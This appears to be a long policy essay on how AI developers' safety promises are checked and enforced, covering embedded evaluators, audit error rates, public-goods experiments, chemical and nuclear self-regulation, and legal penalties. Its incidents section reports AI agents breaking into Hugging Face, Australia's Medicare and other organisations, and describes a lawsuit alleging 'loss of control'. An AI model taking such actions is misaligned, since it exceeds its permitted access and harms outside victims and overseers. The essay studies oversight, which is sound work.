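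Auditors need funding. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies also run a joint business group, Tom's Guide reports. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should work as an embedded evaluator at a company with which they have other significant business. Their rule would exclude many large firms that have the staff for the job, but an auditor that hopes to sell a company other services later has a reason to soften its criticism.

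### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits for a few days mostly sees what the company has prepared, while an embedded evaluator can notice a cancelled test or a worried engineer if the company's rules allow it. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to very different rules on this.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
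| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limits on which staff they can talk to | Public reports, including an account of the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

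CNA describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Calling an evaluator "embedded" therefore doesn't by itself show whether it could publish bad news.

Anthropic compares its six independent evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel isn't perfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get larger teams with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He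 expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His criticism is a good reason to be cautious about a clean report, but six people could still find a serious fault in the part they examine.

ITPro reports that Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, will help the company find and fix faults during training, and that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This may well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor judge of whether OpenAI had done enough, because it would partly be assessing its own fixes.

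Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, to protect their trade secrets, the companies have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside more than one laboratory at a time. They have some reason to be cautious, since METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

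To find out which members of a coalition are falling short, someone has to compare them, and confidentiality rules make this harder. METR's team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who are working with the company on other projects. Even if METR had a team inside every frontier developer, it could still be unable to say which of them did the least. The companies could solve this by letting each team publish the same few measurements, such as weeks of testing before release.

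### What employees can report

Employees know things that no document contains, for example that a manager shortened a test to meet a launch date. But they may misunderstand what they see or have a grudge, so an evaluator needs to check their accounts against records.

If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts an assessor from Apollo Research, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to the American broadcaster NPR. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for responding to things they learn informally. Even so, an employee without that approval could not report the company to Apollo privately. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague.

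Reporting can put an employee's job at risk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of three employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information, and disputed that it was discouraging contact with evaluators. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But one of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and if so, the dismissals may have deprived evaluators of useful information, whatever the reason for them.

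A company's conduct can undermine a good written policy. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta reasonable marks for its whistleblowing policy but says the company weakens it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism.

### Checks on computing use

Monitoring computing power looks promising because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips for months. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it could report a sudden increase by a developer that had promised to pause, without reading the developer's code.

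A developer's total computing use is much less informative about what the chips are doing. If a developer promised to use 10 percent of its computing power for safety tests but used only 2 percent, its cloud bill would look the same, because the other 8 would go to training or to answering customers' questions. Even a pause might not show, since a developer that delays one training run can use the chips for something else. To verify the 10 percent, an auditor would need the developer's internal records of each job and a rule for classifying research that makes a model both safer and more capable.

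Developers that own their data centres have no outside supplier to report on their computing use, and companies guard this information closely. Anthropic lists computing and training among the commercially sensitive details it won't share publicly, and offers embedded evaluators deep access instead. Checks on computing use will therefore probably depend on those evaluators for now. The company that keeps the records and whoever pays the auditor would bear the cost.

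OpenAI has released some data on its models' perplexity over time, which thezvi calls an excellent sign. The data could help outsiders see how fast OpenAI's models are improving, but they would need the same data from its rivals to tell who was holding back.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents first

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public warning about OpenAI's agents. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its own technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had better access to the agents than anyone else, but the break-in gave Hugging Face a reason to investigate.

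The outside investigation that followed was valuable, but it had so little time that it could easily have missed something. OpenAI let in three investigators, who had two days on site at first and later got four more, Mother Jones reports. According to METR's report, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 4,000 for each of the investigators' 18 working days. The investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results from these agents were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

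Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Its models had broken into three organisations during faulty security tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. METR is investigating those incidents too. Hugging Face's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to check its old records and find them.

OpenAI's agents also gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government weeks after learning of it. In those weeks the government couldn't examine its systems for damage, and other developers couldn't check whether their own agents had done something similar.

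A coalition could require members to report such an incident within, say, three days. If the deadline ran from when a company learned of the incident, a company that investigated slowly would have more time to report. If it ran from the incident itself, OpenAI would have missed the deadline for the Hugging Face attack even if it had reported the attack the day it found out. A workable rule might combine a short deadline after discovery with a requirement to keep records that an auditor can search.

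California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. That number is an allegation, and a court may not accept the state's definition of loss of control. A company with a high count also isn't necessarily contributing less than its rivals, which may have searched their records less thoroughly. If a coalition punished members for every incident they reported, it would give them a reason not to look for incidents.

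These cases came to light because they affected an outside organisation. When a company cuts a test from twelve weeks to eight, there is usually no victim to notice, so public incidents are a poor guide to how often companies quietly do less than they promised.

### When an audit accuses the wrong company

Auditors will make mistakes. Even Wang and colleagues' two scorers, who answered yes-or-no questions using public documents, disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements before discussing them.

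In a hypothetical coalition of 100 members, 20 have fallen short. An audit flags 70 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 80. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones for AI companies.

| Audit result | Fell short | Kept its promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If an audit of 100 members flags 14 of the 20 that have fallen short and 8 of the 80 that have not, about 64 percent of its flags are correct. More than a third are wrong, even though the audit misjudges only one careful member in ten, because careful members outnumber careless ones four to one. A flag is weaker evidence when fewer members fall short. If only 5 of the 100 had done so, and the audit's error rates were the same, about 27 percent of its flags would be correct.

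Audit errors affect how large a penalty should be and when the coalition should impose it. Suppose a company saves $60 million by cutting its testing short, which raises its chance of being flagged in an audit from 10 to 70 percent. If every flag brings a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to make cheating unprofitable. A company that keeps its promise would then pay an average of more than $10 million per audit because of false flags, which might deter it from joining.

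A second audit of flagged members reduces that problem. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first audit's, it will flag about 10 of the 14 guilty members again, but only about one of the eight innocent ones. About 92 percent of the members that both audits flag will have fallen short. The penalty now has to exceed $125 million, because a careless member has only a 49 percent chance of failing both audits, but the average cost to a careful member falls to about $1.25 million. If both auditors rely on the same redacted documents, however, they will probably make the same mistake.

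Small coalitions need this protection too. Even if all six companies in the Accord kept their promises, an audit with these error rates would have a 47 percent chance of flagging at least one of them. A first flag is therefore a good reason to ask questions and give an auditor more access, but a weak reason to expel a member or announce that it has cheated.

A company that can choose its auditor may prefer a lenient one. Suppose that auditor flags only 30 percent of companies that fall short and 2 percent of those that don't. Its accusations are right more often, about 79 percent of the time with the original 20 careless members, so it may look better than a stricter auditor. But it misses 14 of the 20, and the penalty would have to exceed $214 million to deter the same $60 million shortcut.

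## How groups and industries have dealt with members who did too little

Catching a member that cut its testing short changes little unless the member then loses more than it saved. Suppose a company saves *s* by breaking its promise, and the others catch it with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*. Breaking the promise doesn't pay if

*pF* > *s*

A company that saves $20 million by skipping testing and has a 25 percent chance of getting caught therefore has a reason to comply only if the penalty exceeds $80 million. The penalty could include lost customers or staff as well as money. If the company also has to carry out the skipped testing once caught, it loses the saving too, so the penalty only has to exceed $60 million. False accusations raise the required penalty, as they did in the audit example.

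A voluntary coalition may be unable to impose a penalty that large. The worst it can do is expel a member, which costs the member no more than membership is worth. If membership is worth $50 million, the coalition has to catch more than 40 percent of violations to deter a violation that saves a member $20 million. It can strengthen deterrence by improving its checks or making membership more valuable.

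### Punishment in the laboratory

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people will pay to punish free-riders and whether the punishment makes free-riders contribute. They put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the student who contributed it. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, but a student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything earned 44.

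The students played ten rounds like this and ten with an extra stage. In that stage, they saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce another member's earnings. The first penalty point cost the punisher one token and took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for that round. Further points became gradually more expensive. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while others changed members every round.

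| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Allowing punishment had a very large effect for such a simple change. In the groups that stayed together, 53 percent of students contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, while 82.5 percent contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with it. The threat alone made a difference, because students contributed more as soon as punishment became possible, before anybody had used it.

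Three penalty points would have been enough to make free-riding unprofitable in a group of full contributors, since they would have reduced a free-rider's 44 tokens to 30.8. But in the groups that stayed together, students gave an average of 6.8 points to a member who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average.

Without punishment, contributions fell from round to round, as they do in most experiments of this kind. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than they do. If everybody gives 90 percent of the previous round's average, for example, an average of 10 tokens falls below 4 by the tenth round. Safety testing can decline in much the same way when firms match their least careful rival.

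### Retaliation and unequal power

Fehr and Gächter's rules made punishment safer and more accurate than it would be among AI developers. Every student knew exactly what the others had contributed, so nobody could mistake a contributor for a free-rider. Among AI developers, a faulty audit could lead to a careful company being punished. Students learned only the total punishment they had received, and the computer shuffled the order in which it listed the other members, so they couldn't take revenge on a particular punisher. An AI company would usually know which rival had accused it and could retaliate.

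According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), free-riders in human groups usually strike back, when they can, at the contributors who punish them. Even the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments sometimes punished people who had contributed more than average, though much less than they punished free-riders. In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran similar games with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some of those groups, people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and the threat of punishment no longer improved cooperation.

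A coalition could give one member most of the power to punish. Güth and colleagues (2007) had one member of each group contribute before the others. Groups with such a leader contributed more, especially if the leader could exclude a member. But when groups had to appoint a leader themselves, only a minority managed to, even though groups with leaders did much better. This is discouraging for the AI industry, where no company has agreed to let another lead.

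Nikiforakis and colleagues (2010) let some group members punish more effectively than others. These groups cooperated about as well as groups whose members had equal power, as long as punishment was equally effective on average. Unequal power therefore doesn't seem to prevent cooperation or add much to it. The stronger members punished more and earned more.

Exclusion is also easier in a laboratory experiment, where an excluded student loses the income from the project. An excluded AI developer loses only the benefits reserved for members, such as early warnings of security flaws.

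### Who pays for the punishment

Punishing a free-rider costs the punisher money but helps everybody, so members may leave it to someone else. Suppose one of six developers cuts its testing, and another could get it to restore the testing by ending a joint project. Ending the project would cost the punisher $5 million, and the restored testing would be worth $2 million to each of the five careful developers. Together they would gain $10 million, but the punisher would end up $3 million worse off, so each of the five would prefer that another did it.

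The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished free-riders even when they were very unlikely to meet them again, apparently because free-riding made them angry. Executives get angry too, but they have to explain the expense of punishing to a board. They also do business with the same few companies every year, so they have more to gain from a reputation for punishing and more to fear from retaliation. It is hard to know whether the reputation or the retaliation matters more.

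Members can avoid the problem by paying for enforcement before anybody has cheated. If the six developers each put $1 million into a body whose staff investigate and penalise members, none of them has to decide later whether a particular case is worth the trouble. A member could still refuse to pay its $1 million, but the others can notice a missing payment much more easily than a shortened test.

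There is some evidence that people will voluntarily join a group that can sanction its members. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, participants chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group with no such powers. Many initially preferred the group without sanctions, but by the end 92.9 percent had chosen the one with sanctions, according to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the experiment for AI agents. However, participants could switch groups every round at no charge, which is easier than leaving an industry agreement after investors and customers have heard about it.

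### Language models in the same games

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds together. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, chose a group with or without sanctions, and decided how much to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend a token to give another agent one token or take three away.

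Researchers compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, a free-rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
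| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. The agents' explanations fit this, since o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, while Llama wrote about increasing the project's earnings, though the experimenters hadn't told the agents what to aim for. The broad pattern held when the experimenters varied the rules and the wording of the instructions for these two models.

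The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in that company's training could be responsible. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting come from one run each. At its medium setting, o3-mini never free-rode, and more reasoning made it contribute more. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since.

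Players that contributed more did not always earn more in this game. GPT-4o earned the most although it contributed five tokens fewer than Llama, and o3-mini at its high setting earned less than the 40 tokens each player would have received by doing nothing. Punishment is the likely reason, because each token spent on it destroys three more. Human players in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the reverse.

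Later experiments found that the threat of punishment doesn't work on agents as it does on people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that punishment raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly reduced agents' contributions. The agents also showed almost no sign of retaliating. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their group. In 30 runs they never proposed that members pay to punish one another, and left penalties to an overseer or the simulation itself. They may have avoided the problem of who pays for enforcement, or they may have written the kind of rule common in their training data.

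*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives good reasons to distrust agents as substitutes for people. Bin Tareaf tested twelve models with public weights. In a public goods game, eight of the eleven models with usable results started near the human level of contribution, but none ended near it. In another game, swapping the order in which the two options were listed reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The models' training data may also include descriptions of the famous experiments used to test them. Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of such agents can support only exploratory claims.

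All these experiments tested how models act under particular instructions, so they don't show how the companies that make the models would act. Those companies have shareholders, competitors and legal departments, and unlike the models, they don't receive 20 new tokens each round.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Some older industries have had to protect a shared reputation that one careless firm could ruin. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that a comparable AI accident would damage every developer's reputation.

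The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required its roughly 180 members to adopt it. As Nash points out, firms can enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association without joining, so one might expect strict rules to drive members away. Associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

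Responsible Care recommended more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but decided for itself how much to reduce and by when. It assessed its own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A member of the association's board described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, partly because competition law restricts how rivals may punish one another.

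In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) examined whether members nevertheless became cleaner. They used the pollution reports that 3,606 chemical plants had filed with the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is far more harmful than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the normal level for its size and type of production.

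The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that didn't. This fits Olson's argument that those with the most at stake carry the burden. But they also polluted more than comparable companies, and after joining they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox think membership may have worked as a smoke screen, since customers and campaigners couldn't easily tell a diligent member from one that had only signed up.

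The evidence that membership did harm is weak. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it might also miss a real effect. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster than other companies.

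The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in those years, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, a coalition can do some good even when its members do little. Critics who compared members with non-members would still conclude it had failed.

Accidents matter as well as pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, and in 2013 they reported that members' plants released more toxic air pollution but had fewer accidents. Accidents had ruined the industry's reputation, so members may have worked hardest to prevent them. An AI coalition could similarly prevent public incidents while its members neglect dangers that no customer has yet noticed.

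The association eventually added some of the missing checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when Lenox presented a follow-up study that year, the industry answered that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report directly credited his research with Lenox with helping to improve the programme. Companies had largely ignored gentle pressure from one another, but a public comparison by outsiders may have embarrassed them into accepting audits.

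### INPO and the Peach Bottom reactors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than 100 interviews, Rees describes INPO as a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The title refers to the operators' shared problem that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

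INPO's teams, which could include executives from other utilities, inspected each plant and gave it a rating, with 5 as the lowest. They presented the results to the plant's chief executive. INPO also let chief executives see how other companies' plants had done, and the industry's mutual insurer took INPO's ratings into account. INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that could shut a reactor down.

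The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO could achieve without the NRC. Austin (1988), writing for the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC a confidential letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, listing what had happened. The letter gives INPO's account, but the company accepted full responsibility for its failures and said the letter raised no new issues of substance.

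In December 1984 INPO found that performance at the plant was declining and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to him that standards were "unacceptably low". At the meeting about this rating, the managers were so defensive that INPO sent another letter. After operators made an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, Pate went to Philadelphia in April 1986 to express his concern privately. In October 1986 INPO inspected the plant again, found some improvement and raised its rating to 4.

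On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping at work. The company's investigators heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the previous months. Witnesses also described video games and rubber-band fights, and one said that everybody in the control room had been asleep on one occasion.

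INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run, and in its reports it blamed management, apparently correctly. But Pate's chronology doesn't mention sleeping operators until the shutdown, and INPO had raised the plant's rating only five months before that. Many of the problems occurred on the night shift. A visiting team can notice poor training and worn equipment, but operators who know that inspectors are in the building will probably stay awake. Embedded evaluators at an AI company could miss a cancelled test for a similar reason if the company chooses which meetings they attend.

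The shutdown didn't change the managers' minds immediately. In September 1987 they told the NRC the problems were mostly confined to the plant, although INPO and a panel of industry executives had told them that the head office was also at fault. INPO gave the plant a 5 again. When its team presented more criticism in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised he had just reorganised the company.

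Pate had meanwhile bypassed the chief executive, briefing a committee of the company's board in August and sending it his letter the following January. By the end of that month the company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear division, including 12 managers and supervisors, and was looking for another to run it. The shutdown, the NRC's rejection of the company's explanation and INPO's appeal to the board all came within ten months, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. But the board would have had far less reason to listen without the shutdown.

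The NRC had been slow too. Gallo's *Enforcement History* lists serious enforcement actions against Peach Bottom going back to April 1981. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors, citing their complacency and inattention to detail, according to a later NRC document. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for replacement electricity and changes to the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

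The deterrence condition helps explain why the fine achieved so little. Even a certain fine of $200,000 would deter only violations that saved the company less than that. A 1 percent chance of a $250 million shutdown has an expected cost of $2.5 million, more than twelve times as much. But that chance deters managers only if they believe in it, and years of warnings and small penalties gave managers at Philadelphia Electric reason to expect nothing worse.

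Other operators had good reason to care about the Peach Bottom shutdown. Six weeks later, the NRC (1987) sent every reactor operator a notice about behaviour in control rooms and recommended going over the rules with staff. Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to TMIA, a campaign group.

### Which features AI developers share

Responsible Care and INPO each began after a disaster that harmed careful companies as well as careless ones, but INPO had much stronger checks and the backing of a regulator. AI developers have some of the same advantages.

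| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in the 1980s | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked members | The members themselves | Inspection teams, with advisers from other utilities | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; outside auditors due at the Accord's other signatories |
| What they checked | Use of recommended practices | Performance of each plant | Different things at each company |
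| Who heard about a poor result | The association, which offered help | The chief executive and, at Peach Bottom, the board | Depends on the contract; the Accord doesn't require publication |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, never used | A shutdown by the regulator | None that the companies share |
| Competition between members | Ordinary commercial competition | Limited by government regulation | Intense |

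AI developers are closest in number to the nuclear operators. Six companies signed the Accord, few enough for their chief executives to know one another, and METR's team at Anthropic sees more of the company's daily work than an INPO team sees of a plant's on its yearly visit. But AI developers have no common rating, so an executive who receives a critical report can reply that nobody has examined the company's rivals in the same way. A nuclear chief executive whose plant received a 5 knew that most others had done better.

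King and Lenox suggest that an industry needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was informed but wasn't an outsider, since plant operators had founded it. It made up for this by being able to turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. METR, which evaluates AI models, is better informed than most outsiders and more independent than INPO, but it has no equivalent of the NRC to turn to.

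Competition may be an even bigger difference. A utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers when a utility in Georgia improved its training, so operators could share methods and send experts to inspect one another's plants. If Google sent its engineers to inspect Anthropic, Anthropic would worry about its trade secrets, and the inspection could raise antitrust concerns. Independent evaluators avoid some of these problems, but they have less experience running a frontier laboratory than Google's engineers do.

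Two industries aren't enough to show which of these features made the difference, because INPO had nearly all of them and Responsible Care had almost none. The evidence on results isn't comparable either, because King and Lenox could compare members with chemical companies outside the programme, while every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO. Nobody knows how a similar operator would have done without it. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and may deserve much of the credit that Rees gives to INPO.

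The nuclear operators had another advantage that an AI coalition can't copy. A reactor stays in one place and runs for decades, so INPO could inspect Peach Bottom in four successive years and see the same faults return. A frontier developer replaces its best model every few months, so an evaluator who finds a fault in one model may have to start again with the next before the company has fixed the fault.

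## What can be done to an AI developer that falls short

An embedded evaluator might discover that a developer cut its testing from twelve weeks to eight, but can't stop the release. Someone else has to impose a penalty that outweighs the benefit of the shortcut. Possible responses range from a critical newspaper article to a law.

| Response | Who can use it | Use against frontier developers so far | Cost to the user | Main limit in American law |
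|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Anyone | Frequent | Usually small, unless the critic needs the company's cooperation | Defamation law and confidentiality agreements |
| Loss of a selective benefit | Whoever provides the benefit | No clear case | Lost sales or goodwill | Antitrust law, especially if several companies act together |
| Contract terms | Customers and cloud suppliers | No known term that sets an amount of safety testing | A lost product or lost revenue | Antitrust law, if buyers or suppliers act together |
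| Shared liability | Developers by contract, or a legislature | None | Careful companies pay for a careless one | Only a law can bind unwilling companies |
| Compulsory insurance | A legislature | None | Premiums, even for careful companies | Needs a new law |
| Action over a broken promise | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No apparent case over a safety framework | Staff time and a long investigation | The promise must have misled customers about something that mattered to them |
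| Legal duties | Legislatures and regulators | California, New York and the European Union have enacted some | Enforcement, and possibly slower progress | Jurisdiction over the developer |

### Criticism and lost benefits

Criticism is cheap but rarely gets quick results. OpenAI's answer to complaints about its assessors' limited access, for example, committed it to very little.

Critics have more influence when they can cite a law. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by not following its own framework. OpenAI disputed this, but such an allegation can draw the attention of the state's attorney general as well as the public.

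Anthropic already provides a benefit that it could make conditional on conduct. Through Project Glasswing, it gives selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can find and fix security flaws in their software before attackers have a similar model. The first partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. Anthropic seems to have chosen partners for the importance of their software, not for how carefully they develop AI. It could require any partner that builds frontier models to let an outside evaluator check its safety tests.

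The condition would work only if access were worth more to the partner than the cost of complying. A partner that valued access at $30 million a year might accept a $20 million testing programme, but not a delay that cost it $100 million. Access would also lose value once another developer offered a similar model.

Carrying out the threat could hurt a developer's users rather than the developer. If Google lost access, for example, flaws in its browser might go unfixed for longer. Anthropic would do less damage by withholding something that doesn't itself protect people, such as discounts on computing.

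American law generally lets a single company choose whom it deals with, though a company with monopoly power has less freedom. Companies acting as a group have to be more careful about whom they exclude. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to rule that a cooperative of office-supply retailers had automatically broken the law by expelling a member, partly because nobody had shown that the cooperative controlled something its rivals needed to compete. Courts might be less lenient toward a group that controlled the best early warnings of security flaws.

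### Contract terms

A bank that buys an AI model can ask for prompt notice of security incidents, a right to see audit results, and a right to leave if the developer breaks its safety promises. Including these terms takes the bank little effort, but leaving means replacing a product its staff rely on. Most customers are also too small to dictate terms to a frontier developer.

Large customers don't necessarily want more caution. In early 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop limits on how the military could use Claude.

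Cloud suppliers can make a stronger threat because a developer can't easily move a large training run. The suppliers' standard terms already forbid customers to attack other people's computers, so a supplier could plausibly suspend a developer whose agents did that. A term requiring twelve weeks of safety tests would be new, and enforcing it would be expensive for the supplier. If a developer's contract were worth $5 billion a year, a one-month suspension would put more than $400 million of revenue at risk, unless the supplier could rent the chips to someone else.

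### Making other companies pay for an accident

Under *shared liability*, other developers pay part of the damages that a careless developer and its insurers can't cover, which gives them a reason to watch one another.

Suppose one of six developers has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and it could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt. A safety programme costing $50 million a year would halve the chance, but it would cut the developer's own expected payments by only $20 million a year, so the developer would not fund it. If the other five had to cover the remaining $8 billion, the programme would cut their expected payments by $80 million a year in total. They could each contribute $6 million a year to cover the $30 million shortfall and still be $10 million better off.

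A badly designed scheme would encourage carelessness. If all six developers split the $10 billion equally, the careless one would pay about $1.7 billion instead of $2 billion and have even less reason to fund the programme. The careless developer should therefore pay as much as it can before the others pay anything.

American nuclear operators have a scheme of this kind under the Price-Anderson Act. Each site carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators pay into a common pool, up to roughly $166 million for each reactor. They have never had to pay into it, so nobody knows how well it would work. But the scheme gave the members of INPO, the operators' inspection body, a direct financial stake in one another's plants.

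AI developers could sign a similar agreement voluntarily, but the careless ones would have the least reason to join. Amodei seems unlikely to support a compulsory version. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his view that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Under that rule, a careful company would owe nothing for a rival's accident.

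Compulsory insurance would instead charge each developer for its own risk. In the same example, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million if the developer adopted the safety programme. The developer would save $50 million after paying for the programme, without help from its rivals.

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to their record of warehouse fires. If they can't tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk, they will charge careful and careless developers the same. They might also refuse to offer as much cover as a law required, which would stop companies from operating. A mutual insurer, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considered as a way to fund safety research, would have more technical knowledge, but its members would have to show one another how their safeguards work.

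### Broken promises and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A company's statement counts as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The commission has often applied this rule to privacy promises. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over claims that it had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order.

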